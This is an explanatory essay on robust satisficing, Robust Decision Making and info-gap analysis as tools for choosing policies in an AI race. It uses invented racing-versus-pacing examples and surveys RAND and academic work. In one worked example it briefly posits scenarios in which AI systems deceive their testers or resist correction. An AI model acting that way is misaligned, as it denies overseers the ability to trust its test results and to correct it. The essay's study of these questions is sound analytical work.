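# Satisficing thresholds and who defines acceptable outcomes in AI competition

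## What does it mean to seek an acceptable outcome in an AI race?

Robust satisficing is a method for choosing between policies when nobody can forecast their results with confidence. An analyst using it looks for the policy that meets a minimum standard under the widest range of assumptions, rather than the one that does best on a single forecast. This standard, called the satisficing threshold, is the least performance that counts as acceptable. Analysts have used related methods on climate policy and defence spending. In a competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the threshold might be the highest probability of catastrophe that people will accept, or the furthest that a country is willing to fall behind its rival. The method does not set the threshold, so somebody has to choose it, and competitors have reasons to choose differently.

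### Who competes, and over what

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two AI races: a commercial one among a handful of companies and a strategic one between the United States and China. He sees no meaningful regulation of either, so only money and physical limits constrain them. The two races overlap, as in a crisis exercise that Rich Girven describes at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In the exercise, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach, within twelve months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most economically useful mental work. A US company claims to have built AGI already and asks Washington for immediate support.

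A policy here is a whole plan of conduct. A company's policy covers how fast it trains new systems, how much it spends on safety work and what must be true before it releases a system. A state's policy covers subsidies, export controls, safety rules and offers of agreement. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. Many policies fall between the two, and some contain conditions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to a condition in a policy at the AI company Anthropic that allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

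Catastrophe is the gravest outcome an analyst can score, and a floor on it takes the form of a risk ceiling, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe. Competitors also care about the capability gap, the distance between two rivals' AI capabilities in months, index points or another stated unit. A gap floor is the smallest acceptable lead, or the largest acceptable lag, behind a rival. A slower policy may also delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and higher productivity. The European think tank Centre for Future Generations weighs this drawback in *AI Preparedness*, a study of policy options under five AI futures. In its "Plateau" future, slow progress gives society time to build good rules but brings smaller productivity gains.

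Safety can conflict with staying ahead of rivals, as a simple race model from 2016 by Armstrong and co-authors illustrates. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a model in which each developer has a capability and chooses a level of safety. A developer's score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. In an invented example, a developer with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and loses to a weaker one with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The world then has only a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. To win, the stronger developer would have to cut its safety below 0.4.

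### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how much each outcome matters. Under ordinary risk, the odds are known, as they are to a casino running a roulette wheel. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a ranking of uncertainty from the policy literature. Near the mild end, statistics describe the unknowns adequately. At a more severe level, analysts can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Beyond that, the scientific basis for the list is itself weak, and at the most severe level people do not know what they are failing to consider.

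Some parts of the AI race are easier to predict than others. Computing power grows regularly enough to be useful for forecasting, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The danger of the resulting systems is much harder to estimate. In the race model, a developer directly sets its probability of avoiding disaster, which real developers cannot do. They test their systems for hazardous capabilities, but Mengesha cites work by Lukošiūtė and Swanda in which even sophisticated tests failed to capture how risks develop in the real world, particularly under attack or in fast-changing conditions.

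Rivals' responses are uncertain too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which people raced an opponent and chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Participants responded to their opponent's previous choice and their own position, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. The game was stylised and the players were not company boards or ministries, so the result suggests the direction of the effect in a real race, but not its size. If governments do behave this way, one side's comfortable lead makes the other side less careful. Doubt about other people's behaviour can also be harmful in itself. In climate experiments that Mengesha describes, players had to invest together to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, investment collapsed, even among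 players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

People also dispute how much a lead is worth. Advocates of a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, argue that the United States must get there first to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive military advantage. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that such a race defeats its own purpose, this case assumes that states act mainly to survive and know that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage. If the advantage turns out to be small or slow to arrive, a six-month lead may be worth very little. The 2016 race model handles this question with an enmity value from 0 to 1, which expresses how bad a rival's victory is compared with disaster. Analysts have to choose this value themselves because it cannot be measured.

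Experts have not converged on the timing either. RAND and Centre for Future Generations (2025) consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, while some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. The latest large expert survey they found gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, and wording alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues find that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and using the same definitions and data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. The timing matters in every scenario of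 the race because it determines how long safety researchers have to work.

An analyst can always assign a probability to each scenario, but the other parties don't have to accept it. Mengesha describes two ways planning from a single forecast then fails. Either the parties reach gridlock because they cannot agree on the assumptions, or they proceed with too much confidence and the plan fails when events turn out differently.

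### From a stopping rule to a standard for comparing policies

The American social scientist Herbert Simon set out the idea of satisficing in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and introduced the word, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956. He wanted to explain how people choose when they lack the information or computing power to find the best option. For example, a used-car dealer might set a price that would satisfy him and sell to the first buyer who meets it. If nobody does after a few weeks, he lowers the price and waits again. His minimum price determines when he stops looking, and the order of the offers matters because he takes the first good one and never sees the rest.

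In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that a decision maker can look for the best answer in a simplified world or a satisfactory answer in a more realistic one. Policy analysts adopted the goal of a satisfactory answer but stopped examining options one at a time. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, a computer scores every candidate policy in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, each a complete set of assumptions about the uncertain facts. Analysts then compare policies by how many scenarios each one meets the minimum standard in. Users of info-gap decision theory, a related method associated with Yakov Ben-Haim, instead measure how wrong the best estimate can be before a policy may miss that standard.

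Two older rules work differently. To maximise expected value, an analyst multiplies each of a policy's possible results by its probability, adds the products and picks the policy with the highest total. To minimise regret, the analyst measures how far each policy falls short of the best available policy in each scenario, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The scores below, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), are invented.

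| Policy | Systems prove easy to control | Rival races whatever others do | Systems prove hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Partial pacing | 80 | 65 | 40 |
| Full pacing | 50 | 55 | 60 |

Suppose the analyst gives the scenarios probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, from left to right. Racing has the highest expected value, at 74, against 69 for partial pacing and 53 for full pacing. Partial pacing minimises regret, because it never falls more than 20 points short of the best available result, while racing falls 60 short in one scenario and full pacing 50. With a floor of 50, full pacing is the robust satisficing choice, because it is the only policy that meets the floor in all three scenarios. Critics of satisficing object that it ignores how far a policy clears the floor. The rules also overlap in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM researchers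 often define a robust policy as one with small regret over many futures, which makes the floor a limit on regret.

### The choices behind the table

Before anyone can fill in such a table, somebody has to decide which scenarios to include, which outcomes to score and what minimum score is acceptable. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis on military technology, shows how much each of these decisions matters. It applied RDM to two fictitious nations that compete in autonomous weapons and vehicles. One is rich and technologically ahead, while the other is poorer but grows faster and has looser ethical standards.

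Wilmes ran her simulation 5,000 times to find out when arms races occur, each time with a different combination of assumptions about economic growth, procurement delays and how badly each nation misjudges the other's arsenal. The ranges for these assumptions were judgements, some of them her own estimates. For example, she assumed that a nation over- or underestimates its opponent's arsenal by about 25 per cent at most. A wider range would have added scenarios in which a policy that looks safe on the narrower set could fail. She left out open war, trade and third countries.

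Wilmes looked at both whether an arms race broke out and which nation ended up ahead, and the choice between these outcomes changed the advice. Limits on the autonomy of both sides' weapons prevented only a few arms races, because the nations built more systems instead. Under those limits, the leading nation tended to lose whether or not there was a race. An analyst who scored only arms races would therefore give the limits some credit, while one who scored the leader's position would reject them.

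The choice of floor changes how many runs count as failures. Wilmes counted an arms race whenever a nation's defence spending rose by more than 50 per cent in five years, a definition she took from a 1985 work by Diehl. About 40 per cent of her runs met that definition. She separately classed spending above 46 per cent of national output as extreme, which happened in about 29 per cent of runs. Using that threshold as the floor would have cut the failure rate from about 40 per cent to about 29. The results in the invented table are just as sensitive to the floor. If it rises from 50 to 60, full pacing meets it in only one scenario, and racing and partial pacing each meet it in two.

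Better forecasting would narrow the range of scenarios but would not determine the minimum acceptable outcome. Sarma and colleagues distinguish forecasts from values, feasible options, constraints and tolerance for risk, and observe that two decision makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on what counts as "small" regret. They presume that users of the method must set the threshold themselves.

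### How far analysts have applied the methods to AI

Wilmes's thesis is the nearest computational example, but it is about military hardware rather than general-purpose frontier AI systems. She calls her measure regret, yet she ranked strategies by how few of their runs ended in an arms race. That is close to the satisficing form of the domain criterion, which ranks policies by the share of scenarios in which they meet the floor. Two thirds of her arms races involved extreme spending, but she warns against reading the amounts as realistic and offers the model as a guide to the conditions under which races start. In *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, a related study that does not concern AI, Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) used info-gap analysis to divide a defence budget between competing measures. They concluded that robust satisficing would usually be preferable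 where the likelihood and outcome of war are extremely uncertain.

Work applying these methods to frontier AI consists mostly of proposals. The forum series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduced the methods to AI governance researchers and sketched how they might use them. A later forum proposal, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, calls for a simulation that could generate tens of thousands of AI futures, perhaps with the same software that Wilmes used. Its author knew of no past or current computational work of this kind in the field. Mengesha recommends RDM as a way of thinking but does not run a model, and also proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to specified crises.

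The closest qualitative application comes from CFG. Its evaluators began with more than forty policy options for Europe and judged each one's urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across five futures, including a US–China arms race. They kept twenty, giving extra weight to options that evaluators both rated with high confidence and often included in their personal top-ten lists. The selection relies on expert judgement about "strong" performance and sets no minimum score that an outsider could change to see which options drop out. RAND's crisis exercises serve a different purpose. Girven reports on six runs of the scenario with the Chinese programme and the American company, which showed how experienced policymakers struggle under such pressure and what they need, such as credible technical verification.

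Limited searches of preprints and the web on 4 December 2026 found no computational study that applies RDM or info-gap analysis to competition in frontier AI. Governments or companies may have done such work without publishing it.

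## How do robust satisficing and info-gap analysis turn a floor into advice?

Robust Decision Making (RDM) counts the scenarios in which a policy meets the floor, while info-gap analysis measures how large an error the policy can tolerate and still meet it. The two methods can therefore favour different policies even when everybody agrees on the floor.

### The steps of Robust Decision Making

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer models of combat. In April 1982, as a British task force sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. RDM's developers later answered that an imperfect model can still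 show which assumptions a plan depends on, if analysts run it many times with different assumptions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes RDM's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

Analysts and the people with a stake in the decision begin by drawing up four lists. For an AI race, the list of uncertain facts might include how hard advanced systems are to control and how a rival will respond. The list of available actions might include the pace of training, safety spending and export controls. The measures of success might be the probability of catastrophe and the capability gap, and the floor is a requirement on one or more of these measures. The fourth list covers how the actions and uncertain facts affect the measures, and usually takes the form of a computer model.

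Once the computer has scored every policy in every scenario, analysts look for patterns in the failures. In an invented example, full pacing breaches a risk ceiling of 2 per cent in 300 of 1,000 scenarios. A search algorithm looks for a short description of those failures, such as "the rival keeps racing and safety research takes more than four years". If 200 scenarios fit this description and full pacing fails in 170 of them, the description covers 57 per cent of all failures and is right 85 per cent of the time. Analysts have to balance both figures against simplicity, because a description with ten conditions may be very accurate but useless to a minister.

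Analysts then repair the policy, often by making it adaptive. An adaptive policy combines an immediate action with warning signs to monitor and a planned response to each. In the invented case, a government might begin by pacing, monitor the rival's computing power and change course if that power passes a set level. The analysts run the revised policy through the same scenarios, look for new failures and repeat the process.

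The participants can also revise their objectives, including the floor, along the way. This is useful when they did not know at the outset what they would have to give up to meet a strict floor. It can also be abused, because a participant who already prefers racing can argue for a lower floor once the results show that racing breaches the strict one. Recording the original floor and the reason for any change would at least make this visible.

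RDM does not have to end in a single recommendation. In a 2006 passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and his co-workers wrote that RDM "does not determine the best strategy". They saw its purpose as reducing a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM researchers still recommend robustness and satisficing as standards for choosing under deep uncertainty.

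### Carbon taxes and subsidies as a real case

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used an early version of the method to study when governments should subsidise low-emission energy technology as well as tax carbon. Standard economics favours the tax alone unless markets fail in some way, and people disagreed about how serious those failures were.

In their model, energy users chose among high-, medium- and low-emission technologies, such as coal, natural gas and renewables. Each user weighed cost against performance and learned about a new technology partly by asking others who had tried it. New technologies could become cheaper as more users adopted them. The users' choices determined carbon emissions, which reduced economic growth through climate damage.

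The model had more than 40 parameters, and nobody knew the true values of many of them. Robalino and Lempert gave each uncertain parameter a plausible range and then discarded combinations that did not fit the evidence. The model had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995. It also could not let a technology grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in under 20 years, since even growth in 20 years would have been outside historical experience. A computer search found 1,611 combinations that met these conditions, and their projected emissions over the following century differed more than tenfold.

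This filtering would be harder for an AI race. Energy technologies have a long record of adoption, while competition between frontier AI developers has lasted only a few years. Analysts could therefore use history to rule out fewer combinations, and would have to rely more on judgement to set the range.

Robalino and Lempert compared three adaptive policies:

- **Tax only.** The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 per cent a year. It returned to its starting level if the world economy shrank.
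- **Subsidy only.** The subsidy was 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended for good once the technology had half the market, or if the technology had not reached 20 per cent after 15 years.
- **Combined.** Governments used both the tax and the subsidy.

Testing these policies across every dimension of uncertainty would have taken too long and produced results too complicated to interpret. Robalino and Lempert therefore used statistics to find the parameters that most influenced the future market share of low-emission technology. They kept four: how quickly costs fell with use, how much users learned from each other, how strongly users disliked risk and how much their preferences differed. They added the severity of climate damage and ran the policies on a grid of values for these five parameters, holding the others at their averages. The policies were therefore compared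 on this grid, not across all 1,611 futures that fitted the evidence.

They scored the policies by regret at each point on the grid, measured in the present value of world economic output from 1995 to 2045. The subsidy alone was never viable. The tax alone did best where users had similar preferences, learned little from each other and saw little reduction in costs. Elsewhere the combined policy generally did better, because the subsidy brought in willing early users whose experience lowered costs and informed everyone else.

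Robalino and Lempert then asked what probabilities would lead a decision maker to prefer the combined policy, instead of following the usual order of estimating how likely each condition was and calculating the best policy from that. They found that odds of about one to two that early adoption brought important wider benefits were enough. Two officials who put the chance at 50 and 80 per cent could therefore support the same policy without settling their disagreement.

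As a last check, Robalino and Lempert searched roughly 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for cases that contradicted their conclusion. They found that the tax alone did better where users learned nothing from each other, where they learned little and had identical preferences, and where energy costs had no effect on growth. At other points, the results varied too much by chance to separate the policies. These exceptions narrow the conclusion but don't overturn it, since most of them resemble the conditions under which the tax had already done best. The model itself is a greater concern, because Robalino and Lempert say its assumption that users learn from a random sample of others is almost certainly a poor match for real networks. An earlier version with a different formula for climate damage also gave results less favourable to the combined policy.

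The study shows how RDM handles disagreement about facts and where the combined policy loses less output than the tax, but it sets no floor for judging whether the loss is acceptable. To turn the study into robust satisficing, somebody would have to set a limit, such as a regret of no more than 1 per cent of output, and count how often each policy stayed within it.

### Two forms of the domain criterion

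The satisficing form of the domain criterion supplies that count. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a university lecture, defines it with a formula. Let U(a, s) be the score of policy a in scenario s, let τ be the floor and let n be the number of scenarios. Then:

D(a) = (number of scenarios in which U(a, s) ≥ τ) ÷ n

A policy that meets the floor in 700 of 1,000 scenarios has a D of 0.7, and the analyst prefers the policy with the highest D. For a risk ceiling, the inequality is reversed because a lower probability of catastrophe is better. Doss-Gollin's example compares a low, a medium and a high dike under three amounts of sea-level rise. With a floor of $1 million in net benefit, the medium dike passes in all three scenarios and the others each pass in two. With a floor of $3 million, the medium and high dikes tie.

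The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed the original domain criterion, which had no floor, in the 1960s. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, Starr gave equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to the scenarios, then chose the option with the highest expected value on the largest share of those assignments. A simpler version counts the scenarios in which an option has the highest score. The satisficing form differs from both by giving an option credit wherever it is good enough, even if another option is better.

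The difference matters for the invented policies in the earlier comparison of racing and pacing. The scores in brackets are for three cases, in this order: systems prove easy to control, a rival races whatever others do, and systems prove hard to control.

| Policy and scores | Scenarios where it is best | Scenarios where it scores at least 50 | Scenarios where its regret is at most 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
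| Racing (100, 70, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial pacing (80, 65, 40) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Full pacing (50, 55, 60) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Racing comes first if the analyst counts the scenarios in which each policy scores highest, despite its score of 0 when systems prove hard to control. It also comes first under Starr's full method, with the highest expected value on 40.7 per cent of all possible probability assignments, against 32.6 per cent for partial pacing and 26.7 per cent for full pacing. As in the earlier comparison, a floor of 50 favours full pacing and limiting regret favours partial pacing. All three results come from the same scores, so an analyst who calls a policy "robust" without naming the criterion leaves out the most important information.

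A floor on regret also has a serious weakness when the outcome is catastrophe. If every available policy carried at least a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, the least dangerous one would have no regret on that measure and would pass. A risk ceiling of 2 per cent would fail them all, and the participants would then have to look for new policies or reconsider the ceiling. Limits on regret suit problems where people mainly want to avoid missing a better option, but they cannot replace a risk ceiling.

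The choice of scenarios also affects the count. In Doss-Gollin's example, a dike meets its floor in 70 per cent of scenarios when the analyst spreads sea-level rise evenly between 0 and 2 metres. The same dike meets the same floor in 90 per cent of scenarios when the analyst concentrates them between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. So if pacing meets a risk ceiling in 80 per cent of scenarios, the analyst can't treat that as an 80 per cent probability of success without reason to think that the scenarios occur in those proportions.

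### Info-gap analysis and the size of a tolerable error

Info-gap analysis replaces the count with a distance. The calculation has three ingredients.

The analyst begins with a best estimate of whatever is uncertain, such as the proportion of dangerous behaviours that safety tests miss, and draws nested sets around it. The set of size h contains every value that differs from the estimate by at most h, so at h = 0 it contains only the estimate. The analyst assigns no probabilities to these values and does not claim to know how large the error could be. The analysis also needs a performance requirement, which is the floor.

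Info-gap robustness is the largest h at which the worst case in the set still meets the requirement. For a risk ceiling c, where P(a, u) is the probability of catastrophe under policy a when the error is u, the definition is:

Robustness of a at c = the largest h for which P(a, u) ≤ c for every u in the set of size h

The analyst prefers the policy with the greatest robustness. Critics regard this as the older maximin rule, under which people choose the option with the best worst case. Ben-Haim disputes this.

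Robustness falls, or at best stays the same, as the requirement tightens. Any error that keeps the risk below 2 per cent also keeps it below 3 per cent, so lowering the ceiling from 3 to 2 cannot widen the range of tolerable errors. Robustness is zero when the requirement equals the performance that the best estimate predicts, unless small errors do not worsen the policy's results. If the estimate predicts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and the ceiling is also 1 per cent, even a tiny error in the harmful direction breaches the ceiling. To gain protection against error, a decision maker usually has to accept a requirement looser than the predicted result.

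Most real problems have more than one uncertain quantity, so the analyst must also decide what size of error in one quantity to treat as equivalent to a given error in another. For example, an h of 1 might stand for a doubling of the hazards that tests miss together with a 10 per cent error in the estimate of a rival's computing power. Another analyst might pair the doubling with a 50 per cent error. The definition of robustness leaves this choice to the analyst, and the choice can change which policy is more robust.

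### How a stricter risk ceiling can favour the more fragile policy

An example with invented numbers shows how the floor affects the advice. Under policy A, a careful developer stays well ahead of its rivals and relies heavily on automated safety tests. Under policy B, it slows down to add manual checks. It then depends less on the tests, but a less careful rival gets closer. The uncertain quantity u is how many more hazards the tests miss than the analysts estimated. A u of 0 means that the estimate is right, and a u of 1 means that the tests miss twice as many. For now, u runs from 0 to at most h. The probability of catastrophe, in per cent, is:

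- 1 + 4u under policy A
- 2 + 1.5u under policy B

An analyst who trusts the estimate prefers A, because its predicted risk is 1 per cent and B's is 2. But the risk under A rises much faster as the tests get worse. Since the risk rises steadily with u, the worst case in each set is where u equals h. Setting 1 + 4h equal to the ceiling c and solving for h gives policy A a robustness of (c − 1)/4. The same step for B gives (c − 2)/1.5.

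| Risk ceiling | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Policy that info-gap analysis favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.25 | 0 | A |
| 2.6 per cent | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 5 per cent | 1 | 2 | B |

With a ceiling of 2 per cent, A can tolerate tests that miss 25 per cent more hazards than expected, while B has no margin. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, A can tolerate twice as many missed hazards as expected and B three times as many. The advice switches from A to B when the ceiling rises above 2.6 per cent, which is the risk under both policies when u is 0.4.

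Under the stricter ceiling, the policy that is more sensitive to error therefore ranks higher, which is awkward for anyone who chose a strict ceiling out of caution. Suppose a government sets the ceiling at 2 per cent, adopts policy A and then discovers that the tests miss twice as many hazards as its analysts believed. The probability of catastrophe is now 5 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent under policy B. Both figures exceed the ceiling, but the formula did not account for how far each would exceed it. The government might still have good reason to choose A if it is confident that the error is small, but that is a judgement about likelihood, which info-gap analysis leaves out.

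The reversal occurs because A has the better predicted outcome and B is less sensitive to error. If one policy were better on both counts, it would be more robust at every ceiling it could meet, and the parties could agree on it without agreeing on the ceiling. An analyst can check whether such a policy exists before anyone debates the exact ceiling. In this example, people who propose ceilings of 3 and 5 per cent have no practical disagreement because both ceilings favour B, but the choice between 2 and 3 per cent affects which policy is favoured.

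RDM would rank A and B in the same order as info-gap analysis if the analyst spread the scenarios evenly over values of u from 0 to 3. At a ceiling of 5 per cent, A would pass in one third of the scenarios and B in two thirds. The two methods can disagree when a policy recovers from large errors. Suppose policy C has an emergency brake that stops training when the tests are much worse than expected. Small shortfalls do no harm and large ones trigger the brake, but when u is between 0.1 and 0.3 the problem is large enough to breach the ceiling and too small for anyone to notice. Policy C has an info-gap robustness of only 0.1, yet it meets the ceiling in about 93 per cent of the scenarios. An analyst who trusts the best estimate to be roughly right should worry about a weakness so close to it, while one who puts little trust in the estimate has less reason to treat that narrow range as special.

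### Opportuneness and favourable surprises

Errors can also be favourable. Safety tests may work better than expected, or a rival may be more willing to cooperate. Info-gap users measure this possibility with the opportuneness function. The analyst picks a target better than the predicted result and finds the smallest h at which at least one value in the set would achieve it. A low h is desirable here because it means a small favourable error could be enough.

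If u in the example can also be negative, down to −1, where the tests miss nothing, the robustness figures stay the same because the worst case is still the largest positive error. To reach a target risk of 0.5 per cent, policy A needs tests that miss 12.5 per cent fewer hazards than estimated, so its opportuneness is 0.125. Policy B needs tests that miss no hazards, so its opportuneness is 1. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, B is therefore more robust, but A can benefit more easily from a favourable error. Both differences arise because A is more sensitive to errors in the estimate of how many hazards the tests miss.

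Robustness guarantees that the policy meets the ceiling as long as the error stays within h. Opportuneness is only the amount of error that would make the target possible, and the actual error may go the other way. A decision maker can use opportuneness to see what a cautious choice gives up, but the calculation contains no rule for trading opportuneness against robustness. When the bad outcome is irreversible, as a catastrophe from AI could be, a decision maker has good reason to secure the ceiling before considering the target.

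### Adversaries who deceive and innovate

In *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*, Ben-Haim (2018) argues that info-gap analysis particularly suits conflicts between states. An engineer can predict a missile's flight from the laws that govern it, but an adversary deceives and innovates. Deception corrupts the evidence. Innovation leaves analysts without a record from which to estimate probabilities, a point Ben-Haim takes from the economist Frank Knight. He also draws on the economist G.L.S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper, who observed that people act on what they know. Since nobody can know today what somebody will discover tomorrow, some of tomorrow's behaviour is unpredictable, even to the people who will carry it out.

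This description fits AI competition well. A developer can conceal the size of a training run or hold back its best system. A research team may unexpectedly find a cheaper training method that closes a capability gap in months, and both sides will then change their plans.

Ben-Haim still wants analysts in such conditions to use what they know, both to predict a plan's results and to find out where it is vulnerable. They can answer "How wrong could we be and still achieve our goal?" from their existing estimate and model. Ben-Haim accepts that this leaves "How wrong are we?" unanswered, because the answer depends on things they do not know. In the example above, a robustness of 2 for policy B is no evidence that the tests will miss fewer than three times the expected number of hazards.

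Ben-Haim's main historical example is the Tet offensive of 1968. American intelligence analysts saw unusual military preparations by North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces, but believed that their enemy would not attack during the Tet holiday. The attack came during the holiday, on 31 January. Ben-Haim argues that the American assessment had low robustness, because without this one assumption the same evidence made a broad offensive possible and perhaps even plausible. The example makes a good case for checking which assumptions an assessment depends on, though Ben-Haim admits that hindsight helps. It is less convincing as a case for measuring robustness as a distance, because a yes-or-no belief has no natural scale. Ben-Haim calls the change in the assumption small, but analysts who considered the holiday sacred to the Vietnamese would have called it large.

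In Ben-Haim's hypothetical example, the United States has a fixed budget to help India build up its forces and wants to limit China's power at sea. Supporting India's navy has the better predicted result, but China might respond with a much larger naval build-up of its own. Supporting India's army would draw some Chinese resources towards the land border, which would help less, but the effects are less uncertain. Ben-Haim suggests that a robust satisficer might choose the army because that option more reliably provides adequate control of the sea.

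The word "adequate" sets the requirement here, as the risk ceiling does in the example of policies A and B. Supporting the navy is like policy A in that it has the better predicted outcome but is more sensitive to error. If the United States required more control of the sea than supporting the army is predicted to deliver, the army option would fail even if the prediction were correct. Ben-Haim acknowledges that people can make the requirement as modest or as ambitious as they like, and that robustness changes accordingly. He gives good reasons to distrust a single prediction about an adversary but none for preferring one requirement over another, and his examples do not test whether governments that used the method made better decisions.

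He also applies the idea to rules for changing course. In one example, a government judges a campaign against insurgents by five questions and changes its strategy only if all five answers indicate that it should. If a change is necessary, one wrong answer will prevent it, whereas a rule that requires only four answers would still allow the change after one error. The same reasoning applies to an agreement under which AI developers would pause if a set of safety tests indicated danger. A developer could block a necessary pause by hiding one result if the rule required all five tests to agree, but would have to hide two if it required only four.

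## Is robust satisficing a sound way to choose?

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM is a recent tool for decisions whose effects play out over very long periods, so nobody can yet check whether its users chose well. The studies they mention look at how decision makers use and perceive the tools. For now, the case for robust satisficing depends mainly on argument rather than on a track record.

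Supporters of robust satisficing argue against relying on a best guess, because a policy that is best on one set of probabilities may be disastrous on another that the evidence does not rule out. The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, accepts that the evidence leaves many probabilities open, but still advises policymakers to estimate them as well as they can and maximise expected value. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, warn that trying to maximise in such conditions may be self-deceptive. They would instead ask what outcome is good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Critics question what "widest" can mean without probabilities, and why anyone should stop at "good enough".

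### Does counting scenarios bring probabilities back?

Analysts use robust satisficing when the evidence does not justify a probability for each scenario. But to say that one policy meets the floor in more scenarios than another, they have to decide how much each scenario counts. If these weights are never negative and add up to one, and exactly one of the scenarios is true, the weights have all the mathematical properties of probabilities. Critics conclude that analysts are still using probabilities the evidence does not justify.

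The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this connection in 1972. They measured the robustness of the first step in a long plan by the share of acceptable final plans that it left open. Mogensen and Thorstad report that the three researchers noted that this criterion is equivalent to maximising expected utility with equal probabilities if acceptable outcomes score 1 and all others score 0. The same is true of the satisficing form of the domain criterion. If each of n scenarios has probability 1/n, and a policy scores 1 where it meets the floor and 0 elsewhere, its expected score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the floor.

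The equal weights can decide the result, as the invented comparison of racing and pacing shows. With a floor of 60, racing leads full pacing by two scenarios to one, because full pacing passes only when systems prove hard to control. The analyst could replace that scenario with three more detailed ones, in which systems deceive their testers, resist correction or fail in unfamiliar conditions. If racing and full pacing keep their original scores in each, full pacing leads by three to two. The analyst has in effect raised the probability of the hard case from one third to three fifths without learning anything new about AI.

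Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply for analysts who count probability assignments instead of scenarios. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any probability of catastrophe from 1 to 20 per cent. An analyst could ask how much of this range leaves a policy's expected result acceptable. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that probabilities attached to probabilities average out to a single figure. If every value in this range were equally likely, that figure would be 10.5 per cent, and the analyst would again be relying on one best guess.

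The reply is that weights on a set are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is true. The philosopher James Joyce holds that incomplete evidence calls for an equally incomplete opinion, which the whole range expresses. On his view, no single value in the range is the correct one, so the weights measure the size of each part of the range rather than how likely it is to contain the truth.

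Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this reply will persuade. RDM researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. People may also find the weights appealing only because they think of them as probabilities. The reply fails altogether for sets of scenarios, which RDM studies use more often, because exactly one state of the world is the true one. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid in that case.

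RDM users can still reduce this problem by testing how much the result depends on the weights. With a floor of 50, full pacing passes in every scenario, so no choice of weights can put another policy ahead of it. With a floor of 60, full pacing overtakes racing once the hard-to-control case has more than half the weight. Officials can debate whether that case is more likely than not, much as they could debate the odds that Robalino and Lempert calculated for carbon policy. This makes the judgement about likelihood explicit, but the analyst can no longer claim to have avoided it.

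### Why settle for good enough?

Suppose the computer has scored every policy, and one is better than another with no added drawback. Choosing the worse one seems irrational, but a test that checks only whether policies meet the floor rates the two equally if both meet it. The strength of this objection depends on what "satisficing" means, and Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish three uses of the word.

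Simon described satisficing as a way to end a search, as with his used-car dealer. This reasoning cannot justify the choice rule in RDM, because RDM users compare all the policies side by side. It does help explain shortcuts earlier in the process, such as testing policies on a manageable selection of futures.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses "satisficing" to mean relying on rules of thumb instead of optimising. Robust satisficing partly fits this description, since its users do not maximise expected utility. They do maximise the share of scenarios in which a policy meets the threshold, but Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a shallow kind of maximising. Someone who chooses between two flats by counting the features on which each is better also maximises a number, but few people would call that optimisation.

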